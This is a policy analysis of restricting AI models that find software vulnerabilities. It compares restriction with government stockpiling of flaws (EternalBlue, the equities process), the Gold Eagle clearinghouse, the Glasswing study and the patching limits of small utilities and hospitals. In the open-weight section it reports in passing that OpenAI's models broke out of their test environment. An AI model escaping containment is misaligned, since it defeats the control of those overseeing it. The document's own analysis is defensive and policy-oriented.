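Many attackers are already doing well without the restricted models. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used hacking frameworks, programs that let a model carry out an attack step by step. Security testers originally built these frameworks for defence, but attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

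A reseller gets around the developer's user approval as well as its prices. If it passes a stranger's requests through an account it already controls, the developer hasn't checked the person using the model. Closer monitoring may eventually expose such an account.

The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Restricting the strongest models would not have stopped these attacks. But the attackers were not using a stream of newly discovered flaws, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. The restrictions may have helped to keep them from finding such flaws, though the report's findings are not enough to establish this. Epoch AI mentions a more sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and its launch caused no cyber catastrophe. This shows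 that a launch with safeguards need not be disastrous, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen without them.

The case for a short delay is also stronger because some attackers would have to wait longer than others. In a 2025 assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential for advanced hacking in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. A criminal gang that relies on such models gets a new capability when someone publishes the weights or resells access, which may be months after a second laboratory matches the first. A state that can steal a model or build its own may not have to wait. Restrictions therefore protect a hospital better against a ransomware gang than against a foreign intelligence service.

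Even a few months of scarcity can be useful. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The advantage can also continue after attackers catch up with one model, because defenders may have a better one by then. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a defender with a six-month lead could use models that handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the attacker's can. But a better model does not guarantee a better defence. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Unlike an attacker, a defender who lets a model change a hospital's network has to worry about breaking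 it.

### Open-weight releases and foreign developers

A licensing law could lengthen the lag by stopping developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. In principle, it could stop American companies from doing so if the courts allowed it, although the White House's voluntary framework does not cover open models.

The American government could do little to enforce a licence requirement on Z.ai. It could forbid American cloud companies to host GLM-5.3 and American businesses to use it, but a criminal in another country could keep running a copy. The ban would mostly affect people who obey the law, including defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

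Open models let a security team keep its code private, and they can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If open models were banned, a small water company would lose both the privacy and the savings.

Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, whom The Next Web also quotes, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The installation times in the table above support Papadatos on this point, but they do not show that an American ban would help the hospital, since the gang could use a foreign model.

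Strict rules in one country could even shorten the lag. If Congress delayed every American release by 60 days and Chinese laboratories kept to their schedule, a six-month lag would become four months. American developers would lose sales, and customers who could not wait would have more reason to choose a Chinese model. Restricting access might partly offset the shorter lag by making distillation harder, because competitors need access to a model to collect the answers they train on.

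Developers could delay an open-weight release, which is a milder option than a ban. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is much too short for most organisations to receive and install the fixes, but the delay shows that a Chinese developer may be willing to give defenders a head start without an American law. A longer delay would be easier to sustain if the United States and China both required it, because neither country's developers would then lose customers to the other's by waiting.

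## How government stockpiling of software vulnerabilities compares

Restricting a model gives defenders an advantage only while attackers lack an equally capable one. Intelligence agencies similarly depend on others not having the same knowledge when they keep zero-day vulnerabilities secret instead of reporting them to the vendor. In 2017 one of those vulnerabilities leaked, and attacks that used it disrupted hospitals and shipping. Critics of restricted access fear that something similar could happen again. The comparison is fairly weak for a model itself but much stronger for the software flaws it finds.

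### Why governments keep flaws secret

Suppose an agency discovers an unpatched flaw in a popular phone and uses it to read a suspected terrorist's messages. If the agency tells the manufacturer, a patch will protect everyone, including the suspect. If it doesn't, it can keep reading the messages, but every other owner remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The agency can't protect only its own citizens without revealing the flaw, because anyone can study a patch to find out what it fixes.

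American officials have often justified keeping software flaws secret by assuming that "nobody but us", or NOBUS, can find or use a given flaw. In 2013 Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a weakness that would take four acres of supercomputers to exploit. The assumption is reasonable for a weakness like that, but much less so when finding the flaw takes only skill and patience. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that if other people rarely find the same flaws and the flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose them.

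### How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works

The US government decides whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh their competing interests, or "equities". The Washington Times (2017) reported that the Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017, amid growing concern about hacking tools the government had lost.

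An agency must submit a flaw if it is not publicly known and the government discovered it after 16 February 2010, when the first version of the process took effect. The agency describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosure or secrecy. A secretariat at the NSA then has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five business days to claim an interest.

The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, decides whether the government discloses a vulnerability or keeps it secret. Its members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the director of national intelligence. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, they take a majority vote, which an agency can contest before the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure,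 the government should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible. If it chooses secrecy, it must reconsider every year.

The charter lists four groups of criteria but does not say how much weight each should get:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do and whether users would install a patch.
- **Intelligence and law enforcement:** how useful the flaw is and whether another method would work as well.
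- **Commerce:** how industry would react if it learned that the government had known.
- **International relations:** how foreign partners would react.

The exemptions are broad. An agreement with a foreign government or private company can limit what the United States may disclose, so an agency that buys a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement may be unable to report it. The process also excludes badly configured devices, products designed without security features, and flaws that researchers report for prompt disclosure.

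The public learns little about the results. The secretariat writes an annual report, but only a summary has to be unclassified. A 2019 law required more figures for Congress and a short public count. According to the first count, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in earlier years. The count did not include the number of flaws that remained secret.

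In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its review. That percentage can be misleading because it does not show how long the agency used each flaw before disclosing it. The flaw behind EternalBlue, for example, would count as disclosed even though the agency used it first.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run programs on another computer without a password. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA used it for more than five years and gathered extremely valuable intelligence.

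In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. How the group obtained them is not publicly known. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the health service estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

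NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. It used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, but it also stole passwords, so it could reach computers that had the patch. The shipping company Maersk lost computer systems at 17 of its 76 port terminals and had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

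The NSA was only partly to blame, because Microsoft's patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, and most of the infected health service computers ran a version of Windows that the patch covered. But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, even a hospital that took a year to install patches would have been protected against EternalBlue long before 2017.

Others can also obtain a secret exploit without a leak. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used variants of NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

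### How often other people find the same flaw

The NSA lost EternalBlue in a leak, which doesn't test the NOBUS ("nobody but us") assumption that others are unlikely to discover the same vulnerability independently. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often independent discovery happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, used a private research group's records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws that were not already public. Over all 14 years, outsiders found about 40 percent.

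Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead looked for duplicate reports of the same flaw. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Two or more parties had independently reported 340 of them, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

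The original version of the Harvard study gave a higher range, 15 to 20 percent, which Naked Security reported at the time. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that Google's automated testing system had generated many of the supposed Chrome duplicates. They also withdrew a claim about the NSA's stockpile, because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws the agency holds.

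Small differences in the yearly rate at which outsiders find the same flaws matter when an agency keeps them for a long time. If outsiders find a constant share *r* of the flaws still secret each year, they find 100 × [1 − (1 − *r*)^5] of every 100 in five years.

| Source of the rate | Found each year | Found within five years, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median | 5.7% | 25 |
| Herr and colleagues, revised overall rate | 12.7% | 49 |
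| Original Harvard study, low end | 15% | 56 |
| Original Harvard study, high end | 20% | 67 |

The 5.7 percent figure is probably too low, even on RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half. BASIC, a British security think tank, points out that the median lifetime was only 5.07 years, which would mean that about half the exploits were gone after five years. The 5.7 percent is likely lower partly because it is a median of yearly figures, so a few years with many discoveries have little effect on it.

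Applying the Harvard study's rates unchanged for five years probably overstates how many secret flaws become known. More than 60 percent of the duplicate reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so a flaw that survives the first month may be harder to find than average.

However, both studies miss discoveries that nobody reports. The journalist Hanno Böck objected that RAND could not know how many flaws outsiders had found without seeing every other group's secret collection. A foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw would probably keep it secret too, which is the case that worries defenders most.

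The estimate of about half in five years is therefore rough, but it is high enough to make NOBUS a poor general assumption. Officials also can't easily tell which flaws are safe to keep secret. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or the affected system, that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay hidden.

### What AI does to the rate

Both studies predate AI models that can find serious flaws. Such models could raise the rate by greatly increasing the number of capable searchers. Suppose six groups each have a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in a given year. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6 percent, close to RAND's figure. If AI enables 60 groups to search equally well, the chance rises to 45 percent a year, and outsiders would find about 95 of 100 such flaws within five years.

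But searches that use AI may not be independent of each other. Ablon and Bogart note that researchers who use the same techniques may find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Two teams that run the same model on the same code would probably find and miss many of the same flaws. An agency that uses a commercial model to find a flaw should therefore expect that the model's other customers can find it too. A flaw that current models miss is safer to keep secret, at least until a better model arrives.

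The effect on the public also depends on who finds the flaw next. If a defender finds it, the vendor can patch it, and users become safer even though the government loses a secret. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Some may have been in a government's stockpile. Giving defenders a capable model first makes it more likely that the next person to find a flaw will fix it, which is a strong argument for differential access.

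Licensing also creates a conflict of interest for the government. An approved user who repairs widely used software may remove a vulnerability that an intelligence agency is secretly using. Officials who help choose the approved users may therefore have a reason to prefer slower repairs. There is no public evidence that American officials have acted on this motive.

### How far the analogy goes

The two kinds of secret have five main points in common:

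| | A flaw kept secret | A restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | An agency can enter systems that others can't | Approved users can find flaws that others would miss |
| Closed decision | A board of government agencies | The developer, sometimes with officials |
| Theft or leak | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue | Outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor |
| Independent discovery | Someone else finds the flaw | A rival builds an equally capable model |
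| People who were never told | Hospitals and shipping companies that use the software | Organisations whose software has flaws that approved users know about |

The theft of a model would be more serious than the theft of an exploit, because the damage could last longer. EternalBlue stopped working on computers once they had Microsoft's patch for the flaw it used, but a stolen model could go on finding new flaws after earlier ones were patched. A model's weights may be harder to copy unnoticed, though, because they are much larger than an exploit.

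The comparison in the last row of the table is less exact. Hospitals did not know before 2017 that EternalBlue existed, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly. An organisation without access to the model could at least prepare by exposing fewer systems to the internet, though it would not know which flaws the approved users had found in its software.

The most important difference is that a model like Heron can still find new flaws after a security team has used it to find and fix a thousand. A stockpiled vulnerability is a single flaw, so the NSA couldn't have Microsoft fix the one behind EternalBlue and keep using the exploit against updated computers.

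Restricted users may therefore fix what they find without giving up their advantage. Their fixes can also help people who never use the model. If a router manufacturer uses Heron to repair its software, a hospital that installs the update benefits.

For this reason, the usual remedy for stockpiling does not apply directly to models. Critics of stockpiling want governments to report flaws to vendors so that the vendors can fix them. The closer equivalent is to report the flaws Heron finds, because publishing Heron itself would give attackers a tool for finding flaws that nobody has fixed. A restricted model creates a stockpile when its users keep its findings secret.

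### Who has to report what a model finds?

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies to government agencies, so a private company with access to a restricted model doesn't have to submit the flaws it finds. A company has good reason to fix flaws in its own products, but less reason to spend time on flaws in another company's products, especially a competitor's.

Some users might also be tempted to sell vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues cite a report that in 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Google's entire reward programme for people who report flaws paid out just over $17 million in 2025. Pesoli and colleagues stress that the highest prices are for exclusive, working attack tools rather than for bugs alone, but a model that can write exploits makes it easier to turn a bug into a working tool.

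A licence could deal with this fairly simply by requiring approved users to report any flaw they find in someone else's software to the vendor within a week, and forbidding them to sell it. The developer's logs would help enforce these rules, because they would often show when the model found the flaw.

Early government access raises a similar problem. In RAND's data, people took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw, and a capable model may be faster. The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 could therefore be long enough for an agency to add new exploits to its stockpile.

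The order neither forbids this nor mentions the equities process. Under the 2017 charter, an agency should normally submit to that process any new flaw it finds with a developer's model. However, the order, as printed in the Federal Register, makes the government's access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". These presumably protect the developer's secrets, but if a developer wrote them broadly enough to cover flaws found with the model, the charter's exception for private agreements might let an agency keep those flaws secret.

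The government's access may continue beyond 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Agencies could therefore use these models to find software vulnerabilities throughout the year.

The review board may also be too slow to handle the number of flaws. If agencies used Heron to find 1,000 flaws in a year, a board that met monthly would have to consider about 83 at each meeting. It would be better for agencies to automatically report every flaw they find with a commercial model, unless the board votes within a few days to keep it secret. NOBUS is least plausible for these flaws, since other customers have the same model. An agency could still get an exception for an important intelligence operation, but it would have to justify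 it.

### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the executive order directed the Treasury to work with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for such findings. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, find and confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches.

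The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The White House (2026) announced that it had already begun to collect and prioritise software flaws from several industries, but did not say how many. At the end of July, Mayer Brown considered important questions still open.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 fiscal year funding for it.

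The order mentions distributing patches, but it sets no deadline for telling a vendor about a flaw and doesn't specify what happens if the vendor fails to respond. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, slightly overstated the problem in June when it complained that the order doesn't address how flaws found by machines will reach defenders.

Experts thought the government's larger claims were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

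Companies may hesitate to submit their software flaws. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that does so could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury's involvement may make banks especially cautious, because one of its bureaus supervises national banks. A legal guarantee that regulators would not punish prompt reports would help, provided banks still had to fix the flaws.

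A collection of unpatched flaws would also attract thieves, a risk the Congressional Research Service warned of in July. In November, a cyber incident affected systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). Nothing public connects the incident to Gold Eagle, but it suggests that the clearinghouse should store as little detail as possible and delete it once users have installed the patch.

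As of early December 2026, Gold Eagle is still a voluntary programme. The White House is reorganising how it handles cybersecurity after leadership changes, so responsibility for the clearinghouse could shift.

Neither the executive order nor the launch announcement explains whether Gold Eagle's findings enter the equities process. Under the charter, the answer seems to depend on who found the flaw. If a company submits a flaw so that the vendor can fix it quickly, the exemption for prompt disclosure may apply, and the board would not consider keeping the flaw secret. If government staff discover the flaw while working for the clearinghouse, the ordinary rule seems to require submitting it to the equities process, and the board could then vote to keep it secret.

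This uncertainty matters more because the NSA helps run the clearinghouse and hosts the secretariat of the equities process, while its own intelligence work benefits from secret flaws. If the NSA learned of a flaw through Gold Eagle, it might be able to use the flaw before the vendor released a patch.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. A 2023 Atlantic Council paper found that these disclosures could reach the Ministry of State Security, which also conducts hacking operations. Gold Eagle is voluntary and defensive, but American companies might still worry about giving unpatched flaws to a programme in which an intelligence agency takes part.

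The government could reduce the risk by publishing a rule that requires Gold Eagle to send every confirmed flaw to the vendor promptly and bars agencies from using a submitted flaw for hacking in the meantime. The NSA would lose some opportunities to gather intelligence, but companies would have less reason to keep their findings to themselves.

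## How restricted access can leave civilian infrastructure operators less protected

Reporting a software flaw to the vendor protects nobody until the vendor writes a patch and somebody installs it. Large software companies have teams for this work, while a small water utility may have one part-time technician. Restricted access could therefore keep the best defensive tools and findings within a few approved institutions and out of reach of others at risk.

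### Four premises and a missing step

The argument that restriction causes siloed defence has four premises:

1. Approval favours organisations with security staff and ties to government.
2. The tools, and the flaws they find, stay with those organisations.
3. Water utilities, hospitals and local power grids run old systems and are mostly outside the approved group.
4. Attackers get a similar capability anyway.

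If all four are true, attackers will eventually have tools that the weakest operators lack, but that does not show that the restriction causes this gap. If everyone could use the model, a utility with nobody to install patches would gain little, and its attackers would get the model sooner. Critics must also show that wider access would help the utility, directly or through the companies that serve it.

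Approval favours large organisations, at least for the strongest models, as Anthropic's choice of members for Project Glasswing showed. OpenAI's lower tier is much more open, but an applicant still needs someone who knows what to ask the model for. Attackers will probably catch up, since open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability.

Findings may not stay within the approved group, because a company that repairs its software normally sends the repair to every customer.

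### What Project Glasswing changed

The best evidence on this point is Mosk's November 2026 study of Project Glasswing. A published software flaw normally gets an entry in an international list, with the date, the affected company, the severity and often the name of the finder. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 from China's national database. Mosk used two catalogues, one kept by the US cyber agency CISA, to identify the flaws known to have been used in attacks.

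The study follows 13 firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview: the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. Mosk measures the change in the number of published flaws at the firms with access between October 2025 and September 2026, and subtracts the change at the Chinese firms. The difference is the effect of access if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Mythos.

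That difference is 0.784 on a natural log scale, which means the Glasswing firms published about 2.2 times as many flaws as they otherwise would have. Before the launch, they had averaged 29 a month each, so the effect was about 36 more per firm each month.

| Outcome at the Glasswing firms | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 267 Chinese firms | About 120% more |
| Flaws published, to May 2026 only | 26 large firms outside China | About 40% more |
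| High-impact flaws published | Chinese firms | About 150% more |
| Flaws found by the firm's own staff | The same firms before access | From about 4 to 32 a month per firm |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down by about two thirds, from 1.4% |
| Number of flaws exploited | 26 large firms outside China | No detectable change |

Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also excluded, does not change the first result, but only nine had usable data, and they contributed 10 flaws in total. A more useful check, which treats the programme as if it had started a year earlier, shows no effect.

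Much of the gap between 120 and 40 percent arises because the two comparisons cover different months. The comparison with large firms outside China has to stop in May, because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. In those first two months, the comparison with Chinese firms also gives modest increases, of roughly 27 and 68 percent, and its largest increases come later. The later months are harder to interpret, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in the summer and Chinese firms could not use it either. Some of the 120 percent may therefore reflect access to American models in general.

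Vendors did not become slower at fixing flaws. Mosk checked this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, and ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The organisations that distribute Linux also kept up, with a median delay of one day. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and published. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still unpublished. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, and at that rate publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Anthropic's count may include flaws found by other partners, so this is only a rough guide to the backlog.

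Outside researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws, now had to compete with Mythos but could not use it. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers did not leave the market, so some of the benefit spread to products that Mythos had not examined. However, these percentages reflect small numbers of flaws. Among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the Glasswing firms' code, the drop amounts to about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years, and part of it may continue an earlier decline.

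The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any attack being prevented. Suppose companies publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14. If companies then publish 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.6 percent. Mosk thinks something like this happened, and calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. Still, publishing so many more flaws did not visibly increase the number that attackers exploited, which is reassuring. The data can rule out a doubling of that number, but not a moderate rise or fall.

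Anthropic also chose the firms, which are some of the largest and best-staffed software companies in the world. A model that doubles their output might do much less for a manufacturer with three programmers.

### Whose systems the repairs reach

Mosk's results give supporters of restriction a good answer to the claim that findings stay with the firms that have access. When software is widely used, giving a few vendors access can protect millions of organisations. A rural hospital that uses Windows, Chrome and Cisco equipment, for example, can receive the Glasswing firms' fixes without applying for access or knowing that Mythos exists.

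Critics can also use the same results, because the study stops when the vendor publishes a fix, and Mosk has no data on whether users installed it. The table below follows six systems that a hospital or utility might own. Its entries are reasoned interpretation rather than findings of the study.

| System | Does a Glasswing firm's repair help? | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | Yes, within days | Very little |
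| Hospital server running a supported version of Windows | Yes, after installation | Staff to test and install the patch |
| Scanner running an operating system that its maker has abandoned | Usually not | A replacement, or isolation from the network |
| Pump controller from a small manufacturer | No | A manufacturer able to find and fix its own flaws |
| Billing program written for one utility | Only its standard components | Somebody to review the custom code |
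| Remote control with a factory password | No, because there may be no software flaw | A new password and no direct internet connection |

Cheap network equipment is another gap in protection. The router makers Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link are among the five Chinese firms with the most published flaws in the study. A clinic that uses one of their routers depends on a manufacturer that could not get Mythos. Attacks on Chinese firms' products also come to light more slowly. When a flaw was exploited, the first public evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after the flaw was published, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing firms.

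The extra patches may even increase the danger for operators who are slow to install them, since attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong. In the comparison with large firms outside China, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Most of that code never leads to an attack, and researchers often write it to demonstrate a problem. But it would make it easier to attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

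The finding that exploitation did not rise is only partly reassuring for these operators. Mosk counts exploited flaws, not victims, so a flaw used against one bank counts the same as a flaw used against 500 clinics. The study also covers no more than three months after publication. The water utility in the earlier example took 150 days to install a patch, so an attack on it in the fourth month would fall outside the study.

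### Operators with nobody to install the patch

Rural water systems are among the most exposed operators in the United States. Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that these systems are severely short of money, have ageing and insecure equipment and usually employ no security experts. Local governments face similar problems. Shea (2026) describes attackers using AI against cash-strapped communities in *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning*.

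A utility might normally turn to its state for help, but states are short of resources too. In a September survey, state technology officials said they needed more money, staff and federal support to protect water, energy and health care (Jones, 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*).

Hospitals have more staff than water utilities but are attacked more often. The health care sector reported 804 large data breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people, according to *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026). The FBI ranked the sector as the top target for ransomware and other hacking that year. Rural hospitals also have fewer resources than most other infrastructure operators.

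Old equipment makes patching both slower and more urgent. A water plant cannot simply restart the computer that controls its pumps, because the town needs water all day. A technician may have to wait for planned maintenance, get the equipment maker's approval and arrange to run the pumps by hand if the update fails. Hospitals have the same problem with machines that keep patients alive.

A moderate increase in updates can therefore overwhelm a small operator. Suppose a technician can test and install 10 updates a month and vendors send 8. If vendors start sending 16, the backlog grows by 6 a month and reaches 36 after half a year. Updates would increase less than published flaws, because vendors combine many repairs in one update.

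The technician doesn't need to install everything at once, however, because only about 1 percent of the flaws in Mosk's data were exploited within two or three months of publication. A reliable list of the urgent ones could save a small operator a lot of work. It would have to arrive quickly, because before Glasswing more than half of the exploited flaws in the member firms' products were already under attack when they became public.

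CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws covers some products much better than others. It included 72 percent of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' products but only 6 percent of those in Chinese firms' products. A clinic that follows the catalogue could therefore still miss an attack that uses an unlisted flaw in its router.

### Warnings that arrived late

The US government has tried for years to share what it knows about cyber threats with infrastructure operators, most of which are private. Sharing often becomes difficult when an agency learns of a planned attack from a secret source and classifies the information, because a utility technician without a security clearance cannot read it. The agency can write an unclassified version, but this takes time, and the secret details it leaves out may include the ones the technician needs.

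In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 56 industry representatives how well the sharing of cyber threat data worked. Only 27 percent said they were getting timely and usable warnings to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). Representatives also complained that they lacked clearances, access to classified information and a secure way to exchange it.

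Thirteen years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) found that many of the problems remained. One group outside the federal government said the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. All 14 federal agencies in the review acknowledged that they had not fully solved the problems in their sectors. MeriTalk's summary lists security concerns and poor timing among the main problems, but also a lack of money and weak relationships, so declassifying more information would not have been enough.

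By September 2025, CISA was holding monthly classified briefings for infrastructure organisations and giving other agencies unclassified material to pass on. But GAO still listed its recommendation to CISA as only partially addressed, because CISA had not compared these efforts with the many other ways the government shares warnings.

This history is more relevant to the warnings a utility needs while no patch exists, such as which kind of controller attackers are targeting and what an intrusion looks like, than to patches themselves. Vendors can send patches to people who have no clearance. If officials treated discoveries made with covered frontier models as classified, utilities would probably have to wait for warnings again. The threshold for those models is already secret, so an operator cannot use it to judge what attackers with a similar model could do.

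### Attacks and outages in late 2026

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including attacks on state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. Both statements appear in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

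The warning supports the premise that attackers get useful AI despite the restrictions, but it is weaker evidence that small operators needed Mythos to defend themselves. The FBI advised looking for suspicious network activity, fixing known weaknesses and preventing unauthorised access. According to the NCSC, ordinary good practice of this kind would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, so a utility that cannot follow the advice has a more basic problem than being refused a frontier model.

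Patching faster has its own dangers. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, the NSA and other large organisations. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, November 2026). But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Skinner notes that the Agriculture Department, whose systems also went down, did report a cybersecurity incident.

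If hurried patching can interrupt systems at the NSA, which employs some of the best computer specialists in the country, a hospital with two technicians has good reason to test an update before installing it on a ward. Patching within hours makes sense for a browser or an office computer, but it may be safer to disconnect a ventilator or a pump controller from the internet first and patch it later.

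### Why wider access could backfire

A developer can reasonably exclude a small operator, because a thief may gain access to the model through that operator's account. Suppose each of 200 carefully vetted organisations has a 0.1 percent chance of having an account stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. If the developer then admits 10,000 small utilities with weaker security, each with a 1 percent chance, it should expect about 100 stolen accounts a year. Monitoring would catch some of the thieves, but they might first use the model to attack other utilities.

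The operator may also be unable to use what it gets. If Heron gave the water utility's technician a list of 300 possible flaws, somebody would have to work out which were real and which mattered. Until then, the list would sit on a poorly protected computer, where it would be very useful to an intruder, and the utility could be in more danger than before.

A pump manufacturer could use Heron to repair a controller that 2,000 utilities own, and a regional security firm could use it to check 100 networks a year. Such companies have the skill to use a restricted model but may be too small or too little known to get approval, and refusing them harms the operators they serve. The siloed-defence argument seems most convincing for such companies, but it supports approving more of them rather than releasing the model to everyone.

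### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Some critics would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning systems that resist attacks and recover quickly whichever model the attacker has. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restriction works only briefly because open models soon catch up. It argues that in the meantime restriction diverts money and political attention from patching and better infrastructure, and that it also concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies.

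The article points out that Mythos finds flaws but does not get them patched. It suggests simplifying the patching process, putting more resources into it and using behavioural analysis, which looks for unusual activity rather than known flaws. For example, a monitoring program might detect that a billing computer has started sending commands to the pumps, and could raise an alarm even if the intruder got in through a flaw that nobody else knows about.

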